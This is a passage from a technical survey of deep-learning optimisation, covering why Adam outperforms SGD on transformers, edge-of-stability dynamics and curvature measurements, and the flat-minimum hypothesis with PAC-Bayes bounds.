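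Batch normalisation was known to work badly with averages taken over the whole dataset instead of each batch, so Ghorbani and colleagues used this explanation to predict that the outliers would return in that case. The outliers did return, in the slow-training network described in the previous section. This result fits the explanation well but doesn't show that the outliers caused the slow training, since changing the averages could slow training in other ways.

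The simpler claim that batch normalisation lowers curvature holds only for some depths. In *PyHessian*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) removed batch normalisation from residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Networks with 32 or 38 layers then converged to sharper minima, judged by the top eigenvalue and the trace, but with 20 layers the trace was lower without batch normalisation. These comparisons are rough because neither measure allows for differences in weight size. They also don't contradict the finding about outliers, since the trace measures total curvature and the ratio measures how unevenly it is spread. Unevenness is more likely than total curvature to explain training speed.

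### Blocks with different curvature

Adam deals with uneven curvature by giving each weight its own step size, rather than by changing the network. On convolutional networks, this brings little benefit over SGD with momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running average of recent gradients. On transformers, Adam usually does much better. In the comparisons below, SGD includes momentum unless stated otherwise.

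Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, found no explanation in the full Hessian spectrum, which had a similar shape in convolutional networks and transformers throughout training. They did find a difference when they computed a separate spectrum for each block of weights, such as the embedding layer (which converts tokens to vectors) or one of the matrices in an attention layer. The blocks had similar spectra in a VGG network but very different ones in BERT, a transformer for text.

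A problem with two blocks shows why this matters. Let every direction in the first block have curvature 1,000 and every direction in the second have curvature 1:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\left(1000\,\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2\right).$$

As with the two eigenvalues in the previous section, the steeper block limits the learning rate. Even with the best single rate, it takes 2,303 steps to reduce the distance to the minimum in both blocks to a hundredth of its starting value. With a rate of 0.001 for the first block and 1 for the second, a single step reaches the minimum in both.

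Separate rates help only if the curvature differs *between* blocks. Suppose that a block of two weights has the Hessian

$$\begin{pmatrix}500.5&499.5\\499.5&500.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

A quadratic loss in two weights can have a Hessian with eigenvalues 1,000 and 1 along the two diagonals, where both weights change by the same amount. The gradients for the two weights are then nearly the same size almost everywhere, so Adam gives both weights nearly the same step size and the problem stays ill-conditioned.

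Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this idea with nine eigenvalues arranged in two ways:

- Unlike blocks: {1, 2, 3}, {99, 100, 101} and {4998, 4999, 5000}.
- Similar blocks: {1, 99, 4998}, {2, 100, 4999} and {3, 101, 5000}.

Gradient descent was far slower than Adam when the blocks had dissimilar eigenvalues, and about as fast when they had similar ones. The full set of eigenvalues was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how they were distributed among the blocks.

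For real networks, the evidence is a correlation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues computed the average distance between block spectra at the start of training. On their scale, it was about 0.1 for two convolutional networks, 35 for MLP-Mixer (an image classifier without attention or ordinary convolutions), 53 for BERT, 83 for GPT-2 and 286 for a vision transformer. SGD fell further behind Adam on networks with larger distances. For a pretrained GPT-2 model, the distance was only 19, and SGD reached nearly the same loss as Adam in fine-tuning.

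The theory is less complete. For a quadratic whose Hessian has separate blocks, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows with $\kappa$, the condition number of the whole Hessian. For a simplified Adam that fixes its step sizes after the first gradient, the number grows with $r\max_l\kappa_l$, where $\kappa_l$ is the condition number of block $l$ and $r$ depends on the starting point. For the unlike blocks, $\kappa$ is 5,000 and $r$ was at most 1,000 in two thirds of simulated starts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that Adam could be five times faster, but they treat every $\kappa_l$ as roughly 1. The block with eigenvalues 1, 2 and 3 has a condition number of 3, which reduces the advantage to less than a factor of two.

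The theory also assumes that blocks barely interact. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) restates the account but does not verify this assumption for convolutional networks. For language models, Granziol and Juarev's test suggests that layers interact substantially.

### Rare words

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) look for the cause of Adam's advantage in the data. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that the frequency of the $k$-th most common word is proportional to $1/k$. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, those ranked below 1,000th are each at least 1,000 times rarer than the most common word, but together they make up about 24% of the text, so a model that learns them slowly will have a high average loss.

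In one experiment, a small GPT-2 model was trained with SGD and with Adam, and the tokens were sorted by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them.

They then created the same imbalance in images by adding some 10,000 classes of five images each to MNIST's ten classes of about 5,000 images each. They made the new images by copying digits and putting a barcode in the corner. Both optimisers fitted the original data, but on the enlarged set gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which were half of the data. A gap between the optimisers also appeared when they trained an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet classes with Zipf-like frequencies. Infrequent sampling of the rare classes doesn't explain these gaps, since the MNIST experiment used the full dataset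 for every update. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD.

The mechanism resembles the two-block problem. If class $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data and has its own weight $w_k$ with loss $\tfrac12w_k^2$, gradient descent on the average loss multiplies $w_k$ by $1-\eta\pi_k$ at each step. The most common class limits how large the learning rate $\eta$ can be, so the weight for a class 1,000 times rarer converges about 1,000 times more slowly. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, so the step size doesn't depend on $\pi_k$.

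Kunstner and colleagues also show that the two accounts overlap. In a linear classifier that has begun to recognise its classes, the part of the Hessian for class $k$ is roughly proportional to the class's frequency, $\pi_k$, so rare words produce blocks of low curvature in the output layer. The accounts differ on balanced data, where differences between layers should still favour Adam but word frequencies have no effect. Early evidence conflicted. With vision transformers on ordinary ImageNet, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found a clear advantage for Adam, but Kunstner and colleagues found no large gap.

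### The gap shrinks with small batches

Two studies from 2025 complicated both accounts. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a language model with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens. SGD matched Adam at a batch size of 64 but did much worse at 1,024. In a model with a billion weights, SGD outperformed Adam at a batch size of 16.

In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), Marek, Lotfi and colleagues tuned four optimisers on a model with 30 million weights, at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. All four reached a similar loss at the smallest sizes, and the differences widened as batches grew. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, SGD with a batch size of 1 and no momentum matched Adam with weight decay at a batch size of 512, though the Adam run used standard settings that were not tuned further. On a smaller model, where they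 tuned the learning rate for every optimiser, SGD was slightly worse.

It is less certain that SGD beats Adam at small batch sizes. Marek and colleagues found that with small batches, Adam needs to average squared gradients over many more steps. If each step keeps 95% of the old average at a batch size of 512, it should keep 99.99% at a batch size of 1. Srećković and colleagues used 95% at every batch size, which probably worsened Adam's results in their small-batch runs.

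Neither word frequencies nor the Hessian at the start of training depends on the batch size, so Srećković and colleagues conclude that explanations based on either can't account for SGD's success with small batches. At a batch size of 64, SGD was no longer especially slow to learn rare tokens.

However, a batch size of 64 also gives 16 times as many updates as a batch size of 1,024 on the same data. In the two-block problem, gradient descent needs thousands of steps even with an exact gradient, because curvature limits the learning rate. More steps can make up for that limit, which larger batches can't remove. Srećković and colleagues found that SGD with large batches kept improving with longer training and could eventually match Adam. Meterez and colleagues report that in their language model, gradient noise set the limit on stable training at small and medium batch sizes, and curvature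 alone set it at large ones. Uneven curvature may therefore still be the obstacle, but matter mainly when batches are large and steps are few.

Adam also gains more from a larger batch. Suppose a weight's true gradient is $g$ and the noise from a single example has standard deviation $s$. With normally distributed noise and batch size $B$, the average step of sign descent is proportional to

$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac B2}\;\frac gs\right),$$

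where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. For $g/s=0.05$ this gives 0.04 at a batch size of 1, 0.31 at 64 and 0.89 at 1,024, because a larger batch gets the sign right more often. SGD's average step is $\eta g$ at every batch size. In simulations by Srećković and colleagues, Adam gained from larger batches on quadratics with similar blocks too, but the gap between the optimisers was largest when the blocks differed.

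### Tests that separate the accounts

The broadest comparison so far comes from Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, who tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimisers on text, images, DNA and molecules. Several of their experiments keep one proposed cause and remove another:

| Model and data | Final training loss of SGD compared with Adam | Counts against |
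|---|---|---|
| Transformer on human DNA, with five tokens, four of them about equally common | 11% higher | Rare tokens as a necessary cause |
| Graph transformer predicting a number for each molecule | 20% higher | Class imbalance as a necessary cause |
| Gated convolutions in place of attention, on text | 10% higher | Attention as a necessary cause |
| Modernised vision transformer on ImageNet with Zipf-like classes | 3% higher | Class imbalance as a sufficient cause |
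| Vision transformer on ImageNet-21K, batch size 256 | 12% lower | A mixture of layer types as a sufficient cause |

The fourth experiment repeats one by Kunstner and colleagues. Changing the architecture and clipping the gradient norm shrank the original gap by 93%. The last experiment is weaker evidence against the block account than it looks, because a mixture of layer types is only a proxy for different spectra.

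Another experiment traced SGD's higher loss to particular layers of a language model. Using SGD for every layer gave a loss 8.5% higher than using Adam. Switching only the output layer to Adam reduced the difference to 2.6%, while switching only the embedding layer reduced it to 5.7%. Using Adam for the output, embedding and normalisation layers reduced it to 1.0%. Both accounts fit this result, since rare words create uneven curvature in the output layer.

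Changing the architecture can also reverse the result on the same data. On ImageNet-21K at a batch size of 1,024, SGD's loss was 13% lower than Adam's for a 50-layer residual network. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues then changed the network step by step. Replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation, which averages over the units for each example separately, cut SGD's lead to 7%. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth version of it, removed the lead. Switching to convolutions that treat each channel separately put Adam 12% ahead. Batch normalisation may therefore explain part of SGD's success on older image classifiers.

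In most of the settings tested, SGD did better than Adam below a certain batch size and worse above it. The crossover came at larger batches for images than for text. But Adam did better at every batch size on DNA, and SGD still did better with the residual network at a batch size of 65,536.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues derive this pattern by comparing upper bounds on the error of simplified versions of the two optimisers. If each eigenvector involves a single weight, which optimiser has the better bound depends on the ratio of the sum of the eigenvalues' magnitudes to the largest magnitude. When this ratio exceeds the cube root of the number of weights, SGD has the better bound at every batch size. When it is smaller, Adam has the better bound either at every batch size or only above a certain batch size. For a million weights, the cube root is 100. If all million eigenvalues are equal,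 the ratio is a million, so SGD has the better bound. If ten are equally large and the rest are zero, the ratio is 10, so Adam can have the better bound.

If the eigenvalues fall as a power law with an exponent below 2/3, SGD has the better bound at every batch size. Above 2/3, the batch size and the gradient noise can also affect which optimiser has the better bound, so the spectrum alone doesn't determine it. In either case, a better upper bound doesn't prove that an optimiser will perform better.

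## Gradient descent at the largest stable step size

The curvature of the loss changes as the weights move. In full-batch gradient descent, where each step uses all the training data, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian usually rises until it reaches the stability limit for the chosen learning rate, then stays close to it. Explanations based on uneven curvature leave out this change. They assume a fixed landscape, in which the direction of highest curvature limits the learning rate and the flat directions therefore train slowly.

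### Where the limit comes from

For a single weight with loss $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, the slope is $\lambda x$, so a step of gradient descent gives

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta\lambda x=(1-\eta\lambda)\,x.$$

If $\lambda$ is below $1/\eta$, $x$ approaches zero from one side. If $\lambda$ is between $1/\eta$ and $2/\eta$, every step jumps over the minimum but lands closer to it. Above $2/\eta$, every step jumps over the minimum and lands farther from it. In a quadratic with many weights, the same happens separately along each eigenvector, so if no eigenvalue is negative, gradient descent is stable as long as the top eigenvalue is below $2/\eta$. For the earlier example with eigenvalues of 100 and 1, this limits the step size to 0.02.

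In the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, the top eigenvalue along the valley $ab=1$ is $a^2+b^2$. With $\eta=0.5$, the stability limit $2/\eta$ is 4. The minimum at $(1,1)$, with a top eigenvalue of 2, is stable, while the one at $(3,\,1/3)$, with 9.11, is not. Gradient descent can stay only at minima where neither weight exceeds about 1.93 in absolute value. The learning rate therefore determines which minima gradient descent can stay at, even though they all compute the same function.

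Because this loss isn't quadratic, exceeding the limit doesn't always cause divergence. Suppose training starts at $(2,\,0.51)$, close to a minimum with a top eigenvalue of 4.25. The error $r=ab-1$ changes sign at every step and grows in size from 0.02 to 0.20 within 25 steps, which raises the loss a hundredfold. Each step also multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by $1-\eta^2r^2$, so the swings bring the two weights closer in size, which lowers the curvature. Training settles at about $(1.86,\,0.54)$, where the top eigenvalue is 3.76. From $(3,\,0.34)$, far above the limit, the swings grow too fast for this effect to stabilise training, and the weights diverge.

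Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that matrix factorisation and two-layer networks often finish training with sharpness further below the limit of $2/\eta$ than deep networks do. They constructed a simple function whose sharpness ends just below the limit, as it tends to in deep networks.

### Curvature rises to the limit

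In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks by full-batch gradient descent at a range of fixed learning rates and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the training loss Hessian. Using all the data at each step removes the sampling noise of SGD, so any instability must come from the step size.

Cohen and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. At $\eta=2/600$, where the limit is 600, the top eigenvalue rose almost throughout training but never reached the limit. They call this rise progressive sharpening. At $\eta=0.01$, the top eigenvalue reached the limit of 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked.

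The top eigenvalue then hovered at or just above 200. The loss kept falling over longer periods, though not at every step, whereas training on a quadratic would have diverged. This regime is called the edge of stability.

Lowering the learning rate partway through training shows that the stability limit had been keeping the curvature from rising. Cohen and colleagues trained at $\eta=2/200$ until the top eigenvalue levelled off at 200, then switched to $\eta=2/300$ at step 6,000. The top eigenvalue immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new limit of 300.

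Training can be very slow if the learning rate is small enough to keep the top eigenvalue below the limit for the whole run. When Cohen and colleagues approximated training with infinitely small steps for a VGG network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, the top eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, the same network finished in 329 steps. Resetting the learning rate to $1/\lambda_1$ at every step, a traditional recommendation, worked much worse than fixing it at the initial value of $1/\lambda_1$.

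The pattern held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a small transformer. It also held with momentum, which changes the limit. In the common form of momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the current one, the limit is $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, or $3.8/\eta$ for $\beta=0.9$.

Progressive sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the top eigenvalue usually fell at the end of training, because confident correct predictions shrink the factor $\ell''$ in the Gauss–Newton matrix. Under SGD, the top eigenvalue did not always settle at a fixed value. Cohen and colleagues did not know why progressive sharpening happens.

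### Why training doesn't diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain the edge of stability using the third-order term of the Taylor expansion. Let $S(w)$ be the top eigenvalue at weights $w$, and $u$ its eigenvector. If the weights are a distance $x$ from the valley floor along $u$, the loss is about $L(w)+\tfrac12S(w)\,x^2$, where $w$ is the nearest point on the floor. The gradient that moves $w$ along the floor is then

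$$\nabla L+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S.$$

The extra term doesn't cancel when the weights swing from one side to the other, since $x^2$ is positive on both. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the swings push the weights towards lower curvature, and larger swings push them more strongly. The term is third-order because $\nabla S$ consists of third derivatives of the loss.

Write $y=S-2/\eta$ for the distance above the limit. Let $\alpha=-\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$, the rate of progressive sharpening, and $\beta=\|\nabla S\|^2$. In the simplest case, Damian and colleagues get

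$$x\leftarrow-(1+\eta y)\,x,\qquad y\leftarrow y+\eta\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\beta x^2\right).$$

These equations produce a cycle:

1. While $x$ is small, the top eigenvalue rises by $\eta\alpha$ per step.
2. Once it passes the limit, $y$ is positive and the swings grow exponentially.
3. When $x$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$ in size, the top eigenvalue starts to fall.
4. Below the limit, the swings shrink and the top eigenvalue can rise again.

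In the two-weight network, the gradient is zero everywhere on the valley floor, so $\alpha=0$. Nothing pushes the curvature back up, which is why training ended below the limit instead of returning to it.

The equations also explain how the loss can fall despite the instability. Apart from the swings, gradient descent follows nearly the same path as a method that minimises the loss under the constraint $S(w)\le2/\eta$. The loss decreases steadily along this constrained path, and the swings add about $x^2/\eta$ to it. Because the swings stay bounded, the loss still falls over many steps. Damian and colleagues found that the equations accurately predicted the loss, top eigenvalue and distance from the constrained path on two small image networks and a two-layer transformer.

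The theory assumes progressive sharpening and allows only one eigenvalue to reach the limit. In practice, the next few eigenvalues also rise to the limit, and the motion then looks much more chaotic.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues gave a simpler description in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024). A central flow is a differential equation for the path of the weights with the swings averaged out. It includes the average push towards lower curvature and predicts both the path and the size of the swings.

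The central flow is particularly useful for adaptive optimisers. Apart from the third-order push, the swings cancel in the average gradient, but they increase the average squared length of the gradient by about $S^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared swing. An optimiser that divides by the recent size of the gradient therefore takes smaller steps when the weights swing. For a version of RMSProp with a single adaptive learning rate for all weights, the central flow matched the average path and the loss curves at different learning rates. An equation that ignored the swings followed a different path.

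### Measuring curvature in a seven-billion-weight model

Most of these experiments used small networks, because computing the top eigenvalue takes many Hessian-vector products. Fast implementations of attention often don't support the second derivatives that these products need. Kalra and colleagues avoid the Hessian and look for the learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss:

1. Take the update direction that the optimiser has computed.
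2. Starting from the previous estimate, double the learning rate until the step raises the loss. If the first try already raises it, halve the learning rate until it doesn't.
3. Repeatedly halve the interval between the last two values until its ends differ by less than 1/16.

The midpoint is the critical learning rate $\eta_c$, and the critical sharpness is $\lambda_c=2/\eta_c$. After the first measurement, the search usually takes five or six forward passes, which compute the loss without its gradient.

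For gradient descent on a quadratic, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared component of the gradient along each eigenvector. It equals the top eigenvalue only if the gradient points along the top eigenvector. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, and 1% of the squared gradient norm lies along the top eigenvector, critical sharpness is 1.99.

The two measures can therefore behave differently. In a small image network trained on full batches, the top eigenvalue rose steadily, but critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped to the limit. In a language model with about 100 million weights, critical sharpness followed the top eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian more closely. Both fell as the learning rate rose during warmup, levelled off while the learning rate was constant, and rose when it decreased.

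Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness in published checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion weights. Its main training stage used four trillion tokens, and a second stage used 50 billion from a more selective mixture. Critical sharpness fell quickly at the start and then rose through both stages. This extends the evidence for progressive sharpening to a much larger model, but it doesn't establish that the model trained at the edge of stability. Kalra and colleagues used batches about 60 times smaller than in the original training, which changes the stability limit, and had to reconstruct Adam's running averages. The learning rate also fell throughout the period when critical sharpness rose, so it's unclear from the checkpoints how much of the rise was due to the falling learning rate.

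Kalra and colleagues also defined a relative version for fine-tuning. It is based on how large a step in the update direction from the new training data can be before the loss rises on other data, such as the original training text. A high value means that even a small step towards the new task damages performance on the old one.

In mixtures of mathematics and OLMo-2's original training data that were mostly mathematics, relative critical sharpness was about ten times higher for the original data than for the other tasks. Adding original data lowered it, but when almost no mathematics was left, the values for mathematics and other benchmarks rose. The values were equal when about 70% of the mixture was original data, and this mixture allowed a larger learning rate than any other without immediately harming any of the tasks.

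To test this, they trained the model on one billion tokens at various mixtures and learning rates. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was usually highest with little original data and a learning rate above the critical value. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was best preserved at learning rates below it. The best compromise was about 60% original data at a learning rate of 0.00003. This is close to the 70% suggested by the measurement, which is encouraging for a method based only on the next step. However, one model and two benchmarks are not enough to show that the method works in general.

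### How long a quadratic approximation lasts

At the edge of stability, a quadratic approximation predicts divergence where real training continues. Meterez and colleagues tested how serious this failure is in their language model with 168 million weights. At each 10% mark of training, they replaced the real loss with one of two approximations and trained on it for another 10% of the token budget. The linearised model treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights but keeps the cross-entropy loss. The quadratic model also linearises the outputs, but replaces the cross-entropy loss with a quadratic whose curvature is the Gauss–Newton matrix.

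The table gives the share of the token budget for which each approximation predicted the fall in the real loss to within 10%. The highest possible share is also 10%.

| Batch size | Approximation | From 50% of training | From 70% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linearised | 1.0% | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| 1 | Quadratic | 0.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 64 | Linearised | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| 64 | Quadratic | 0.0% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
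| 1,024 | Linearised | 2.3% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 1.9% | 4.8% | 10.0% |

The quadratic model predicted the real loss poorly for the first half of training and accurately near the end. Its curvature is fixed, so it cannot show progressive sharpening or self-stabilisation. Meterez and colleagues conclude that the push towards lower curvature is relatively weak late in training. However, the learning rate gradually decreased in these runs. When it stayed constant, the model predicted the loss very poorly, and they suspect the edge of stability is responsible.

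### Instability from noise and from curvature

With small batches, the limit depends on noise as well as average curvature. Suppose that the curvature along one direction has mean $\lambda$ but varies between batches of size $B$ with variance $v/B$. Each step multiplies the average of $x^2$ by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2+\eta^2v/B$. This factor is below 1 only if

$$\eta<\frac{2}{\lambda+v/(\lambda B)}.$$

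For $\lambda=1$ and $v=100$, the learning rate limit is 0.02 at a batch size of 1, 0.78 at 64 and 1.82 at 1,024. With small batches, the limit is roughly proportional to the batch size, so doubling both the learning rate and the batch size makes little difference to stability. With very large batches, the limit approaches $2/\lambda$ and hardly depends on the batch size.

Meterez and colleagues used this difference to identify the cause of instability. They ran the quadratic model from checkpoints at 10%, 50% and 100% of training, with the learning rate and batch size each multiplied by ¼, ½, 1, 2 or 4. When the original batch size was 1, they could only keep or increase it. They held Adam's divisors fixed and repeated every combination with ten orderings of the data.

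For models trained at batch sizes of 1 and 64, higher learning rates needed larger batches to remain stable, which is the pattern that noise produces. For models trained at 1,024, the cutoff learning rate was the same at every batch size, which points to average curvature. Halving the learning rate always made the run stable, so every model was training at no more than about twice its largest stable learning rate.

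*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* reaches a different conclusion about small batches. Cai and colleagues tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs. Their models had 43 to 787 million weights in the October 2026 version, and up to 1.7 billion in an earlier version cited by Meterez and colleagues. A negative eigenvalue makes a quadratic model diverge at any learning rate, so they added a penalty that cancels the negative curvature. They then ran the resulting model at various learning rates and recorded the lowest rate at which the weights moved extremely far. They counted a checkpoint as being at the edge if that rate was within 10% of the actual learning rate.

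Many checkpoints met this condition, but training stayed away from the edge of stability when the batch size was below a threshold. The threshold tended to be higher on datasets where training with large batches did not noticeably worsen the final loss.

The disagreement most likely comes from the length of the simulations. Cai and colleagues ran theirs for 25 to 50 steps, whatever the batch size. Meterez and colleagues let theirs run for 10% of the training tokens, which is about 290 steps at a batch size of 1,024, 4,600 at 64 and 290,000 at 1. An instability that enlarges the swings by 0.1% per step makes them only 5% larger after 50 steps but almost a hundred times larger after 4,600, so a short simulation can miss it.

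Meterez and colleagues also point out that Cai and colleagues varied only the learning rate, so their test can't show whether noise or average curvature causes an instability. But this doesn't explain why Cai and colleagues found no instability with small batches, because raising the learning rate should trigger either kind. The two groups also use different definitions, so a model at half its limit is near the edge for Meterez and colleagues but not for Cai and colleagues. Running Cai and colleagues' test for a fixed number of tokens would show how much of the disagreement comes from the short simulations.

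### Warmup, learning-rate decay and loss spikes

Training often begins with warmup, a gradual increase in the learning rate. Damian and colleagues suggest that self-stabilisation explains why warmup allows a larger final learning rate. If the learning rate is slightly too high for the current curvature, the swings lower the curvature until training is stable again. If it is far too high, the weights diverge before the curvature can fall enough, as they did in the two-weight network from $(3,\,0.34)$. Small increases keep the learning rate from going far above the stable limit and give the curvature time to fall. The fall that Kalra and colleagues measured during warmup fits this account.

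Reducing the learning rate later has the opposite effect. Suppose the top eigenvalue is 200 and the learning rate drops from 2/200 to 2/300. Each step now multiplies the swings by $1-200\times2/300=-1/3$, so their contribution to the loss almost disappears within a few steps. The top eigenvalue can then rise towards its new limit of 300. In Cai and colleagues' language models, training left the edge of stability after a sudden drop in the learning rate. It sometimes returned as the curvature rose, but after a large enough drop it did not return during the rest of the run.

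Self-stabilisation also accounts for some spikes in the loss. The swings have to grow before they can lower the curvature, and the loss rises with the square of their size. Such a spike is part of the process that restores stability, so it doesn't necessarily mean that training is failing. A learning rate that is far too high is still harmful. At a peak learning rate of 0.04, Cai and colleagues estimated that the stability limit was about a tenth of that rate, and the final loss was higher.

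Rare words can cause spikes in another way. As with nearly dead neurons, Adam's divisors for a token shrink towards zero while the token is absent, so its return can produce a very large step. When Meterez and colleagues simulated training, nearly all settings diverged after one such spike until the team removed the 1% of text sequences with the most extreme curvature. The simulations exaggerate the danger because they kept the divisors fixed, whereas in real training Adam updates the divisors before taking the step.

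### Curvature as an effect of the learning rate

At the edge of stability, the learning rate largely determines the top eigenvalue, so the eigenvalue is a poor description of the network or the task. Under full-batch gradient descent, it tends to end near 200 at $\eta=0.01$ and near 100 at $\eta=0.02$, for very different architectures. This makes it hard to treat curvature as the cause of anything else that changes with the learning rate.

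Cohen and colleagues found the edge of stability in networks with and without batch normalisation. This affects comparisons of trainability between network designs, because two such networks trained on full batches at the same learning rate can end up with almost equal top eigenvalues even if one is much easier to train. Comparing them at the start of training, or along a path with very small steps, is more informative because the stability limit hasn't yet affected the curvature.

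The same problem arises for generalisation. In an experiment by Damian and colleagues, full-batch gradient descent performed better on new data with larger learning rates, which also keep the top eigenvalue lower. The lower curvature may have caused the improvement, but a larger learning rate also changes the path of training and the solution it reaches, so the two could occur together without one causing the other. Cohen and colleagues state explicitly that they are not claiming a connection between the top eigenvalue and generalisation.

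Curvature depends on the network and the data as well as the learning rate. The network and data determine how quickly it rises and whether it reaches the limit at all. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Jastrzębski and colleagues kept the learning rate the same but removed the part of each SGD step along the top eigenvector. The top eigenvalue then rose more than usual, which is direct evidence that the swings hold curvature down.

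Smaller batches also lead SGD to regions of lower curvature. If small-batch solutions are both flatter and better on new data, the flatness may therefore be a by-product of gradient noise rather than the reason they generalise better.

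## Large-batch training and the flat-minimum hypothesis

According to the flat-minimum hypothesis, if two solutions fit the training data equally well, the one around which the loss rises more slowly will do better on new data. The idea dates from the 1990s but became prominent in 2016, when researchers used it to explain why networks trained with large batches often did worse on new data than those trained with small ones.

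### Why flat minima might generalise

The original argument concerns how precisely one has to specify the weights. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber surround a solution with a box in which the training error stays below a tolerable level. If weight $i$ can move by $\Delta_i$ in either direction, specifying it takes about $-\log_2\Delta_i$ bits, up to a constant. $\Delta_i$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along that weight, so cutting the curvature to a quarter saves one bit. In *Flat Minima* (1997), they define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights with nearly constant error.

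Short descriptions matter because there are few of them. At most $2^b$ networks have a description of $b$ bits, and the fewer candidates there are, the less likely it is that one fits the training data by luck. With 50,000 training examples and a code chosen in advance, the generalisation gap in error is, with 95% confidence, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln2+\ln20}{2\times50{,}000}}.$$

This is 8 percentage points for 1,000 bits, but 83 points for 100,000 bits, which is no use as a guarantee.

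Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built an algorithm that minimises the training error plus a multiple of the description length. They tested it on 200 noisy examples in two classes, where no method can get below 9.27% error. In ten runs, ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this limit, and their method at most 0.25. The method also switched off all but one hidden unit, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of flatness from that of a smaller network.

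A more familiar argument assumes that the test loss has the same shape as the training loss but is shifted slightly. If the shift is 0.1 and the curvature is $\lambda$, the loss at the trained weights is higher on new data by $\tfrac12\lambda\times0.1^2$, which is 0.005 for a curvature of 1 and 0.5 for a curvature of 100.

The flat-minimum argument relies on sharp and flat valleys shifting by the same distance between the training and test loss, but they may not. In linear regression with $n$ examples and label noise of variance $s^2$, the minimum typically moves by $s/\sqrt{n\lambda}$ in a direction of curvature $\lambda$. The extra test loss from each direction is then $s^2/(2n)$, regardless of its curvature.

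### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") turn the intuition into a theorem about networks with random weights. Choose a distribution $P$ over weights before seeing the data, and let $Q$ be any distribution chosen afterwards. For a loss between 0 and 1, with 95% confidence,

$$\mathbb E_Q L_{\text{test}}\le\mathbb E_Q L+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(40\sqrt n)}{2n}},$$

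where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. Let $P$ be Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each weight, centred on zero, and let $Q$ be the same noise centred on the trained weights $w$. The divergence is then $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. At a minimum, the noise raises the training loss by about half of $\sigma^2$ times the trace, so the bound becomes

$$L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}H+\sqrt{\frac{\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)+\ln(40\sqrt n)}{2n}}.$$

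More noise reduces the last term but increases the middle one. Take $n=50{,}000$, $\|w\|^2=100$ and a trace of 10. The two terms add up to 0.46 at $\sigma=0.05$, 0.26 at $\sigma=0.13$ and 0.53 at $\sigma=0.3$. A flatter solution tolerates more noise and so gets a better bound. Ignoring the logarithm, the best choice of $\sigma$ gives a total of

$$\frac32\left(\frac{\operatorname{tr}H\;\|w\|^2}{4n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

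(Strictly, one has to choose $\sigma$ before seeing the data, but trying several values adds little to the bound.)

Flatness therefore matters only relative to the size of the weights. A solution with a quarter of the trace but twice the weight norm gets the same bound. With a trace of 1,000 in the example, the total would be 1.19, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The theorem gives a reason to expect flat solutions to generalise well, but it doesn't show that sharp ones generalise badly, because a network can have a useless upper bound and a low loss. It also applies to the network with noise added, not to the trained network itself.

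In LMU Munich's *Paper Deep Dive* (2026), Matveev and colleagues summarise a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They report that small weights and low curvature conflict at the edge of stability, and that the best performance requires a balance between them.

### The large-batch experiments

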